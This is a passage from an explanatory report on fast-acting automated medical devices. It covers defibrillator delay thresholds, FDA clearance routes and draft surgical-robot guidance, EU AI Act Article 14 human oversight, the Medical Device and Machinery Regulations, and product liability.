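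Take an invented bone drill that stops when its sensor suggests that it is about to break through. A false stop wastes a minute, which counts as 1 unit of harm. Stopping late can injure the brain, which counts as 1,000 units. The threshold is

1 / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.1%

so the drill should stop even if there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the danger is real. A table saw that detects skin is similar, since a false activation costs a brake cartridge and a blade.

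Now take an invented defibrillator. An unnecessary shock counts as 10 units of harm. If the rhythm is dangerous, waiting 6 seconds counts as only 5 units, because a later shock will probably still work. The threshold is

10 / (5 + 10) ≈ 67%

If there is a 40% chance that the rhythm is dangerous, the device should wait.

*D* is the harm from waiting, which can be much smaller than the harm from the hazard. Untreated fibrillation is usually fatal, but a few more seconds of it may add little risk if the ICD still delivers the shock. A hazard should count as real only if it would cause harm without treatment. A tachycardia that is about to stop on its own doesn't count, even if the ICD has identified it correctly.

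The formula also assumes that waiting would prevent every false activation. If waiting prevents only a fraction *q* of them, *q* × *F* replaces *F*. When waiting reveals nothing new and the hazard can't pass by itself, *q* is zero and the machine should act at once.

### Choosing the delay

Suppose the invented defibrillator detects 100 fast rhythms, of which 40 are dangerous and 60 would end by themselves. After 6 seconds, 50 of those 60 have ended. After 12 seconds, 58 have ended, but waiting another 6 seconds adds 40 units of harm for each dangerous rhythm.

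| Delay before the shock | Harm from delay | Harm from unnecessary shocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 × 10 = 600 | 600 |
| 6 seconds | 40 × 5 = 200 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 300 |
| 12 seconds | 40 × 45 = 1,800 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 1,820 |

Of these three delays, 6 seconds is best. By then 40 of the 50 remaining rhythms are dangerous, so *p* has risen from 40% to 80%. Further delay has also become more harmful, which lowers the threshold to 10 / (40 + 10), or 20%. Because *p* is above the threshold, the device should shock. The calculation doesn't include a human's reaction time.

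The best delay also depends on what the device detects. In MADIT-RIT's delayed group, devices waited 60 seconds before treating the slowest rhythms but only 2.5 seconds before treating the fastest, which are more likely to be dangerous and leave less time to act.

For a real device, nobody knows these numbers precisely, and experts can misjudge them. Doctors in the 1980s had good reasons to favour fast treatment, because the first ICD patients had all survived a cardiac arrest and fibrillation becomes harder to stop the longer it lasts. But early devices didn't store the heart's signals, so doctors couldn't easily see how many shocks were unnecessary. Later, doctors also gave ICDs to people who had never had a dangerous arrhythmia, which made a false alarm more likely.

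In an editorial on the MADIT-RIT trial, quoted by Stuart in *AHA*, a cardiologist advised doctors to wait for certainty before treating. The cardiologist accepted that ICDs would then miss some important arrhythmias, in exchange for better overall survival. Doctors could make that trade with some confidence because the trial had compared several delays and counted the harm from acting as well as from waiting, whereas a test of reaction speed alone would have ranked the conventional settings first.

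## How does the US regulator decide that such a device can be trusted?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge a new device before it goes on sale. The evidence it requires depends on the risk to the patient and on whether a similar device is already on the market. It also matters whether a person could stop the machine in time, but the FDA's most relevant advice on testing this covers devices such as insulin pumps and ventilators, not surgical robots. The FDA usually has far less evidence about a new device than is now available for implanted defibrillators, and doctors had been implanting those for about 30 years before a large trial showed that they should wait longer before acting.

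### Three routes to the market

*Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026) outlines how the FDA chooses a regulatory route for a device. Agler is deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Usually moderate risk, with a similar device on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the older one | The da Vinci robot |
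| De Novo | Moderate risk, with no similar device | The device is safe and effective under rules the FDA writes for its type | MIRA, a small surgical robot |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right | The WaveLight EX500 eye laser |

On the 510(k) route, named after a section of US law, the maker compares the new device with a "predicate", an older device that is legally on the market. The FDA's discussion paper *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) explains the test. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

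The FDA doesn't always require a study in patients. It cleared the early surgical robots as tools for grasping, cutting and holding tissue, after their makers had tested them on representative tasks. A clearance could cover a whole specialty, such as urology, although the FDA had not usually assessed every operation in it.

On the De Novo route, the FDA writes a new regulation for that type of device, with special controls that later makers must also meet. The new device can then serve as a predicate. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* reproduces some of the controls for the MIRA robot. The maker must test whether people can use the robot safely in every setting it is meant for. The labelling must summarise the clinical testing, including adverse events and any comparison group. It must also include a warning that nobody has evaluated the robot's effect on cancer outcomes such as survival,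 unless later data allow the FDA to remove the warning.

Premarket approval requires the maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective, without relying on a predicate. This normally takes a study in patients. Devices that treat conditions affecting only a few thousand Americans a year can qualify for an exemption, under which the maker needs to show only that the probable benefit outweighs the risk.

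### An eye laser goes through premarket approval

Lasers that reshape the cornea, such as the EX500, go through premarket approval. The evidence for such a laser comes from both bench tests and patients.

In a bench test, an engineer can move an artificial pupil at known speeds, fire the laser at a test plate and measure how far each pulse lands from its target. The engineer can also move the pupil beyond the tracker's limit and check that the laser pauses. These tests can include movements faster than most patients' eyes ever make.

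A study in patients shows whether people see better. In the 1990s the FDA published targets for studies of these lasers. After treatment, at least 85% of eyes should see 20/40 or better without glasses. At least 75% should be within one dioptre of the intended correction, and at least 50% within half a dioptre.

None of these targets measures the tracker alone. An eye can end up close to its intended correction even if many pulses missed, because misses in opposite directions partly cancel out. A study is also too small to reveal rare failures. A tracker that never failed in 300 eyes could still fail in about 1% of treatments.

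A study of treated eyes is well suited to judging an automatic machine because its results include any harm the tracker's errors caused. Nobody has to assume that the surgeon would have caught those errors, which a surgeon couldn't do in the 2 ms between pulses.

The labelling then limits the laser to the range of prescriptions the FDA approved and tells surgeons which patients they shouldn't treat. It also has to cover risks, including the risk of an interrupted treatment.

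### Devices that adjust treatment by themselves

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and adjust the treatment to control it, without a person approving each change. Examples include insulin pumps that respond to blood sugar, ventilators that respond to blood oxygen, and machines that adjust an anaesthetic according to brain activity. One of the reasons the FDA gives for automating such treatment is that a person may not have time to control it by hand. Al-Faruque (2023) reports in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* that the FDA added more examples of devices and risks to the final text at manufacturers' request.

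This guidance isn't binding, and the FDA wrote it for devices that regulate something in the body, not for surgical machines. An eye tracker only measures the eye's position, and a robot that stitches bowel doesn't regulate anything in the body. The guidance is still the nearest existing model for judging surgical machines, because it covers devices that act on a patient before anyone can approve the action.

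The maker starts by listing what could go wrong with the patient, the device and the user. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to a drug, and one patient's response can change during treatment. Sensors can drift, drop out or send readings late. A sensor that is accurate enough for a bedside monitor may not be accurate enough to steer a treatment, so the maker can't rely on the sensor's own clearance alone. Two automatic devices can also interfere with each other. For example, if one controls the depth of anaesthesia and another controls blood pressure, the anaesthetic will lower the pressure that the second device is meant to hold steady.

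A simple example shows why differences between patients matter so much. Suppose that a device raises blood pressure with a drug and adjusts the dose once a minute. In an average patient, each adjustment closes 80% of the gap between the actual pressure and the target. If *s* is a patient's sensitivity to the drug compared with the average, then

new gap = (1 − 0.8 × *s*) × old gap

The table starts with a pressure 20 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit of blood pressure) below the target. A negative number means the pressure is above the target.

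| Patient's sensitivity | Gap after 1 adjustment | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 12 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| Average | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Twice the average | −12 | 7.2 | −4.3 |
| Three times the average | −28 | 39 | −55 |

In the most sensitive patient, each correction overshoots by more than the last. This happens whenever *s* is above 2.5, and a test on average patients would not reveal it. The FDA suggests limits on how much treatment a device can deliver and how quickly it can change the rate. In this example, such limits would keep the swings from growing indefinitely, but the device would still treat the patient badly.

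No clinical study could include every combination of unusual patients, faulty sensors and other drugs. The FDA therefore accepts computer simulations as part of the evidence, including tests in which the maker connects the real device to a simulated patient. The maker should check the simulation against data not used to build it. This will be harder for surgery than for blood pressure, because a useful simulation of bowel has to tear, bleed and slip as real bowel does.

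### What happens when the device gives up

A device that detects a fault it can't handle should enter what the FDA calls a fallback mode. If an automatic drug pump loses its sensor, for example, it can keep delivering the drug at a preset rate while it alerts the user. The pump should also show why it changed mode and how much drug the patient has already received, so the user doesn't have to work this out in an emergency.

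If the fallback mode depends on a person, the FDA tells makers to consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and to verify that users can do what the mode requires. A device that falls back to a preset drug rate may leave the user several minutes to respond. A surgical robot that stops with a needle halfway through the bowel could leave less than a second, so its maker would need a fallback mode that works without the surgeon.

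If a device's instructions tell the user to recognise a dangerous condition and intervene, the FDA recommends that the maker show through human-factors tests, which study how people use a device, that relying on the user is an adequate safeguard. This is the most useful recommendation in the guidance for machines that act faster than people, because fitting a stop button and naming a supervisor isn't enough to satisfy it. If a cutter could reach an artery in 0.2 seconds, almost every test participant would fail to stop it in time, and the maker would have to redesign the machine.

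Makers usually run these tests in simulated conditions. But the FDA warns that mistakes caused by automation can be hard to predict, so tests with real patients may be necessary. It also recommends that makers record how users respond to faults during clinical studies. It suggests that trainees experience failed alarms and their own over-reliance on the machine in practice sessions before they face these problems with a patient.

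An automatic device can also hide a patient's decline if it keeps raising the dose to hold blood pressure steady, because the pressure alarm never sounds. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants in 1983. The FDA's remedy is to show the user how much treatment the device is delivering, with an alarm if necessary.

The guidance has two gaps that would matter for a surgical robot. Unlike the industrial standards for light curtains, it sets no maximum rate of dangerous failures, so the maker and the FDA must agree on what is acceptable for each device. It also gives little specific advice about software that learns from data. The FDA asks makers to describe how they trained and tested such software, but recommends discussing the details with the agency first.

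### The robots cleared up to 2023

The review that graded FDA-cleared robots on the LASR autonomy scale is the best source on what the agency had allowed onto the market by the end of 2023. The researchers screened 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots that had entered the market since 2015. About 42 (86%) were at level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement. Three (6%) were at level 3, where the robot proposes a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves it. That leaves four at level 2.

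Most of the robots had come through the 510(k) route, though a growing number used De Novo. The FDA recognised only two as using machine learning, but more manufacturers claimed it in their marketing. Some of those manufacturers may have been exaggerating, or their FDA documents may not have mentioned it, so a hospital couldn't rely on marketing to learn what the FDA had examined.

These figures describe robots that mostly followed a surgeon's hand movements, so they are of little use in predicting how the FDA would treat a robot such as SRT-H, whose learned policy determines its movements around the gallbladder.

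### Can autonomy grow through comparison with older devices?

A common criticism of the 510(k) route is that small changes can add up to a large one. Each new device has to resemble its predicate, but nobody has to compare it with the first device in the chain. A robot could therefore become more autonomous with each version without anyone examining the total change.

The history of surgical robots partly supports this. In 1997, four years after clearing the voice-controlled camera holder, the FDA cleared a system with two more arms, which held instruments the surgeon steered from a console. By 2000 surgeons could use the da Vinci for whole operations, such as removing a gallbladder, and the FDA then cleared it for urology, gynaecology and chest surgery. The FDA originally found these robots equivalent to devices that hold a camera, and in 2015 it still regulated them as "endoscope and accessories".

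Repeated comparison had greatly widened what surgeons could do with the devices, starting from a camera holder, without making the devices more autonomous. The surgeon steered the instruments throughout, and in 2015 the FDA declined to call the machines robots because a robot, by its definition, has some autonomy.

A newer device is a better test of the criticism. Moon Surgical's Maestro uses machine learning to recognise instruments in the camera picture, and it moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument in the centre, whereas the 1993 camera holder waited for a command. Agler gives the Maestro's FDA file number, which begins with a K, the prefix for a 510(k). Autonomy has therefore already grown within the 510(k) route, although in a job where mistakes are fairly harmless, because a surgeon who loses the view when the camera drifts can stop cutting.

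The reply to the criticism is that the 510(k) test already rules out dangerous steps. If a robot decides where to cut, the regulator must ask whether it will choose the right place, a question that doesn't arise with a hand-steered robot. The two devices are then not substantially equivalent, and the new one needs De Novo classification or premarket approval. Agler warns manufacturers that adding autonomy to a moderate-risk device may mean it needs premarket approval.

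The FDA has also become stricter about what it clears robots for. Shapiro and Mullen (2021) write in *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* that it now clears new surgical robots for specific uses instead of as general tools. Both are lawyers who work with industry, and their complaint that the FDA treats robots almost like therapies, responsible for patients' long-term outcomes, suggests that the agency does not clear new robots without scrutiny. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* also includes planned advice on when makers should use clinical data in a 510(k).

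The reply is convincing for a large step, such as a robot that starts to cut by itself, but weaker for a series of small ones. One version of a robot might move the camera, the next might also hold tissue aside, and a third might pull the tissue tighter when it slackens. Each could seem to raise the same questions as the one before. The safeguard depends on a reviewer noticing when the answers change.

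Agler's slides list risks that autonomy may introduce, including that a device may carry out an error before the surgeon can interrupt it. They suggest human-factors tests, bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies and checks of the software's accuracy. These methods can measure the risk, but they don't give the surgeon more time to react. If the tests show that surgeons are too slow, the maker still has to change the machine.

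### Draft guidance for robots that surgeons steer

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of surgical robots should submit. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page document that covers latency, the control of instrument motion and position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training, among other subjects. It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on surgical robots, more than 30 years after surgeons first used one in the US, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a blog post from Medmarc, which insures device companies.

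A limit on latency protects part of the surgeon's time budget, but it does nothing about errors that the machine makes by itself.

The draft doesn't cover autonomous robots or robots that a surgeon operates from another room, although the FDA thinks some of its advice may be relevant to them. It also leaves out certain robots that guide catheters through blood vessels. The stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding would probably be excluded both because they are autonomous and because they guide catheters.

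As Medmarc describes it, the draft covers remote-controlled systems under the "direct control or supervision" of a qualified practitioner. It isn't entirely clear whether this includes a bone-milling robot, which a surgeon supervises but doesn't steer while it cuts. The word "supervision" could include such a robot, but the exclusion of autonomous systems could rule it out.

Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA for other changes, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. They want it to limit the cybersecurity requirements, bring the draft into line with its other guidance and settle questions about animal testing and simulation. The agency intends to finish the guidance soon. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists it among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that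 began in October 2026.

The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on the robots that the draft leaves out. According to the FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency wanted to hear about people's experience with such devices so that it could better weigh their benefits and risks. Medmarc's description of the programme lists terminology, technical questions and ideas for future policy. Since the agency still wants to discuss basic terms, it is some way from deciding how many failures it will accept.

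### Grading risk by independence and consequence

On 18 August, the FDA (2026) released another discussion paper, about medical devices that use generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or other output instead of only sorting data into categories. By the National Law Review's (2026) definition, generative AI must be integral to the device's function. Whether a surgical robot with a learned policy meets this definition may depend on how its software works, but several of the paper's ideas would apply to one.

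The FDA proposes to grade risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow from relying on a wrong output. It would expect more evidence as either one increased. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the levels of independence in increasing order: providing information that doesn't direct anyone, providing information that does, acting under supervision, and acting fully autonomously.

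This improves on a scale that measures autonomy alone, because it distinguishes a robot that moves a camera from one that cuts near an artery. But like the autonomy scales, it doesn't account for speed, so a supervised robot would get the same grade whether or not the supervisor had time to stop it.

The FDA may yet take this into account. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is asking whether software that acts in several steps needs extra oversight when people have fewer opportunities to review it. The FDA already considers time when it decides whether to regulate software that advises doctors. Some of this software is exempt from regulation if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the reasons for its advice. According to Agler, software for time-critical decisions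 doesn't qualify for this exemption.

The paper also suggests testing generative AI in two stages, somewhat as medical schools and hospitals test doctors (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The maker would first test the software's medical knowledge, safety and communication without patients. It would then confirm that the software works in realistic clinical conditions, which would not always require a new study in patients.

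The comparison with doctors has limits. An exam needs to test only a sample of a surgeon's knowledge because examiners know from long experience what else people who pass can do. They have no such experience with learned policies. A learned policy may pass the same test and then fail because a hospital uses a different camera, as part of the rabbit-surgery robot's software did.

One proposed way to confirm performance is to run the software in the background without acting on its output. For a surgical robot, this would mean recording what it would have done while a surgeon operates. This can safely catch gross mistakes. But the tissue responds to the surgeon's movements, so the test can't show what would have happened after the robot's own first cut. Yee and colleagues also found that closely matching the surgeon's movements doesn't prove a robot is safe.

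The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). This has some merit, because small studies can miss rare injuries. If a robot injures 1 patient in 500, a study of 100 patients has an 82% chance of finding no injuries. If hospitals then use the robot 1,000 times a month, careful monitoring should reveal about two injuries a month, but only after those patients have been hurt. The exchange makes more sense for software whose mistakes a doctor can catch than for a robot that finishes cutting before anyone can react.

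None of this is policy yet. The FDA invited comments on 26 questions until 19 October 2026. Innolitics notes that the paper doesn't address whether the agency's existing legal powers would allow the new approach.

### Approving changes to learned software in advance

A maker can improve a learned policy by training it on more operations, but the device is then no longer the one the FDA examined. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new submission. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

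In such a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without asking again, as long as the device keeps its intended use. Changes outside the plan go through the usual process.

A plan could easily cover the neural network that detects when the tissue has stopped moving for STAR, the bowel-stitching robot. It could let the maker retrain the network on new recordings and release the new version if it was right in 95% of a fixed set of test cases. It would not let the maker use the network to select where the stitches go.

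A plan for a policy that controls the robot's movements needs much more care, because a better average can hide a new and rare failure. Suppose that the plan lets the maker release any version that completes 100 test procedures without a failure. A version that fails in 2% of procedures has a 13% chance of passing, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. If the maker tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes by luck is

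1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 75%

The FDA could ask for a longer test and limit how many versions the maker may try. It could also insist on new test cases each time, because a maker who keeps using the same ones will gradually fit the software to them.

A surgeon may also have trouble adjusting to an update, for example if the robot no longer pauses where it used to. A maker who tests only the software would miss this. Testing every update with surgeons would be expensive, but a plan could require it whenever an update changes how the robot moves or when it prompts the surgeon for help.

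What the FDA should accept in a plan for a surgical robot isn't settled. *Regulatory Session* (2026), the Society of Robotic Surgery's agenda for a March meeting, included a discussion of which plans would balance safety with innovation. The simplest candidates for such a plan are parts of the software with one measurable task, such as STAR's motion detector, because an engineer can count the mistakes each part makes before and after every change.

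## Does European law require a human who can intervene in time?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can oversee "high-risk" AI systems and stop them. It sets no time limit, so a device that acts within milliseconds can probably comply. The article won't apply to medical devices before August 2028. Until then, and for devices without AI, the Medical Device Regulation matters more, because it requires manufacturers to address a danger through design before they rely on warnings to the surgeon. In the United States, the FDA recommends that manufacturers who rely on the user to intervene show that this works, but its advice isn't binding.

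### What Article 14 asks for

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the wording in force since 27 July 2026. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the machine, leave some to the deployer, or do both. In surgery the deployer is normally the hospital, and Article 26 of the Act requires it to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

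The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it "in a safe state". They must also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. The table applies these demands to an imaginary eye laser that finds the pupil with a neural network, and to a bowel-stitching robot like STAR.

| What the surgeon must be able to do | Eye laser with a learned tracker | Bowel-stitching robot |
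|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Yes, with training and a good display | Yes, though its mistakes may be hard to predict |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Can cancel the treatment but can't undo a pulse | Can reject a plan and redo some stitches |
| Stop it in a safe state | Yes, by lifting a foot, though too late for any single pulse | Not always, because the needle may be halfway through the bowel |

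The robot is far slower than the laser but has more trouble with the last demand, however quickly the surgeon presses the stop button.

Two phrases in Article 14 make these demands less rigid. Overseers need the abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a riskier or more autonomous machine needs stronger oversight. The context of use could include how fast the machine has to act, but the article doesn't mention speed.

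### Can a machine that acts in milliseconds comply?

On a strict reading, oversight is effective only if a person can prevent the harm. The surgeon can't do that for a single laser pulse, since the next one comes 2 ms later. On a flexible reading, the surgeon oversees the treatment as a whole, and the machine can handle events that are too fast for a person to react to.

The debate has mostly been about AI in general, so neither reading has an obvious defender in surgery. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The imaginary laser would pass a checklist because it has a pedal, a display and a trained surgeon, but it would fail an experiment in which surgeons had to stop a misplaced pulse. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*,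 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the Act for relying on oversight without evidence that it works. Anyone who shares that criticism of the law has a reason to want the stricter test.

The flexible reading has some official support. In its non-binding summary of the article, the European Commission says that oversight should be proportional and can include built-in safeguards. But it also says that humans "must be able to" override the system, so the summary doesn't settle the matter. The Commission's expert group on AI was clearer in its 2019 ethics guidelines. It wrote that human intervention in every decision cycle "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable", and that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

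The flexible reading fits the text better. If every overseer always had to be able to stop every action, the words "as appropriate and proportionate" would have little purpose. Article 14 also presents oversight as a protection against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, including the Article 9 requirement to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The strict reading would also lead to odd results. It would rule out an implanted defibrillator that used a neural network to recognise dangerous rhythms, because the patient is unconscious and no doctor is watching, even if the network made fewer mistakes than the detection rules in existing devices.

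This interpretation doesn't let a manufacturer rely on a surgeon to prevent harm that happens too fast for the surgeon to stop. If a robot could reach an artery in 0.2 seconds, the manufacturer would have to reduce that risk in some other way, and Article 14 would still apply to everything the surgeon has time to oversee. No court has tested this interpretation, and none can test it on a medical device until the duty applies.

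### When is a medical device a high-risk AI system?

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its introductory notes, which help courts interpret it, exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. A skull drill's mechanical clutch falls outside the Act because it doesn't infer anything from input. An eye tracker that finds the pupil's centre with fixed geometry and a defibrillator that only counts short heartbeats probably fall outside it too.

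An AI system in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an independent body and the system is either the device itself or a safety component of it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes software that only adds convenience or automates a task unrelated to safety, but still includes software whose purpose is to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger someone.

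The learned policy that moved SRT-H's instruments around the gallbladder would clearly be high-risk in a commercial robot, as would the neural network in the imaginary eye laser. But a laser with a fixed-rule tracker could fire just as fast and do the same damage while falling outside Article 14. The Act deals with the difficulty of predicting software that infers, which is a real problem but a different one from a surgeon reacting too slowly.

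### When the rules apply, and what may change

The amendments to the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| After 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive, for products that reach the market after this date |
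| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product laws already cover them |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices, including Article 14 |

Many devices will be exempt for longer. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the duties apply can keep selling that model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Retraining a learned policy might count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

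The Commission can also limit duties, including the human oversight duty in Article 14, where another product law already covers them, but only if that law protects people at least as well. This would be hard to show for human oversight, because the Medical Device Regulation has no general requirement that a person be able to oversee and stop a device.

A second reform could exempt medical devices from Article 14 altogether. The AI Act lists product laws in two groups. Products in Section A, including medical devices, have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while products in Section B mostly follow their own laws. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, very few of the Act's provisions would then apply to them. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* notes that the Commission could still add specific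 requirements later.

Parliament had tried to do something similar through the Omnibus. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties that go with it. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted both sets of rules to apply, and its position prevailed, according to the trade association MedTech Europe.

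The debate is now about reforming the device law. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules adapted to AI devices. It also wants hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Parliament expected to vote in its session of 14 to 17 December and would then have to negotiate with the Council. If the reform removes Article 14 before new rules are ready, there could be a period when no specific duty of human oversight applies to AI devices.

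### What the Medical Device Regulation asks for

The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 to medical devices with or without AI. It sorts devices into four classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk). Above class I, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 notified bodies. In the US, the FDA itself decides whether to authorise a device.

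An eye laser should be in class IIb, because it delivers energy in a potentially hazardous way. Machines that treat patients with ionising radiation are also in class IIb, while implanted defibrillators are in class III. Class III also includes devices that diagnose a condition and largely determine the treatment themselves, and the Regulation gives closed-loop systems as an example. An insulin pump that sets its own dose fits this description. An eye tracker probably doesn't, because it measures only position. There would be a good case for putting a surgical robot in class III if it recognised diseased tissue and determined what to cut.

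The manufacturer must support its claims with a clinical evaluation, a review of the evidence that the device is safe and works in patients. For class III devices, this normally includes a new clinical study. For devices in lower classes, the manufacturer can more often rely on published studies or data from an equivalent device.

The most useful rule for fast machines is in Annex I, which sets an order for controlling risks:

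1. Remove or reduce the risk through safe design and manufacture.
2. Add protective measures, including alarms if necessary, against risks that remain.
3. Give users warnings and, where appropriate, training.

If a cutter is 2 mm from an artery and moving towards it at 10 mm/s, the surgeon has only 0.2 seconds to respond. The manufacturer should first consider a slower cutter or a wider safety margin, then an automatic stop. It can't skip these steps and print "the surgeon must watch the cutter" in the manual. An alarm also belongs to the second step, but 0.2 seconds is too short for it to help here.

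The Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without making the balance of benefit and risk worse. Slowing a tool so much that the patient spends an extra hour under anaesthetic might therefore be the wrong choice. Annex I also requires devices that deliver energy to have suitable means of preventing, as far as possible, its accidental release at dangerous levels. Hardware interlocks, which the Therac-25 lacked, are one such means.

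According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the proposed reform would move some software and active implants into lower classes and let manufacturers rely more on bench tests and computer studies. Bench tests suit an eye tracker but are less convincing for a learned policy that has to handle living tissue. The proposal would also extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days, so regulators could learn of a rare failure later than they do now.

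### Machines whose safety functions learn

The Machinery Regulation, which covers industrial robots, presses and saws from 20 January 2027, can also affect surgical robots. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a device that is also a machine must meet the machinery safety requirements where these are more specific than the medical device requirements.

Under the new Regulation, an independent body has to assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. An example would be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes too close. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a neural network that was trained before sale and no longer changes.

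If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and can operate with some autonomy, the Machinery Regulation requires its control system to keep it within its defined task and space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, but the Regulation sets no time within which a person must be able to do this. It exempts a machine from having an emergency stop if the stop wouldn't reduce the risk, for example because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time. Machinery law thus explicitly allows for the possibility that a stop button is useless, while Article 14 of the AI Act only leaves room for that interpretation.

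The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's list, so Article 14 won't apply to it directly. Instead, the European Parliament and Council require the Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that match the AI Act's, including those on human oversight. These must apply by 2 August 2028, so manufacturers of industrial robots may face much the same question as manufacturers of surgical ones.

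### Who pays when the machine causes harm?

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. This date applies to each unit, whereas the AI Act's transition rule applies to each model. A laser sold in 2029 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 as an old model but still fall under the new liability rules.

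An injured patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless, but has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Software now counts as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. If the product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a light curtain, the court also has to consider any failure to prevent it.

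Proving a defect in a learned policy could be very difficult. The directive therefore requires courts to presume a defect in some cases, such as when the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, or when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient can instead show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

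A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming a surgeon who failed to press stop. Suppose a defective robot injures an artery, causing €100,000 in damage, and a court finds the surgeon was careless too. The patient can claim the full €100,000 from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. A surgeon who had only 0.2 seconds to react is unlikely to have been careless for reacting too late, but could still have been negligent in choosing the wrong patient or settings.

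Patients may be able to claim compensation before the device itself injures them. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific's pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a device can be defective if it belongs to a group with a potential defect, even if nobody has shown that this particular device is faulty. Compensation can include the cost of an operation to replace the device, if that is necessary.

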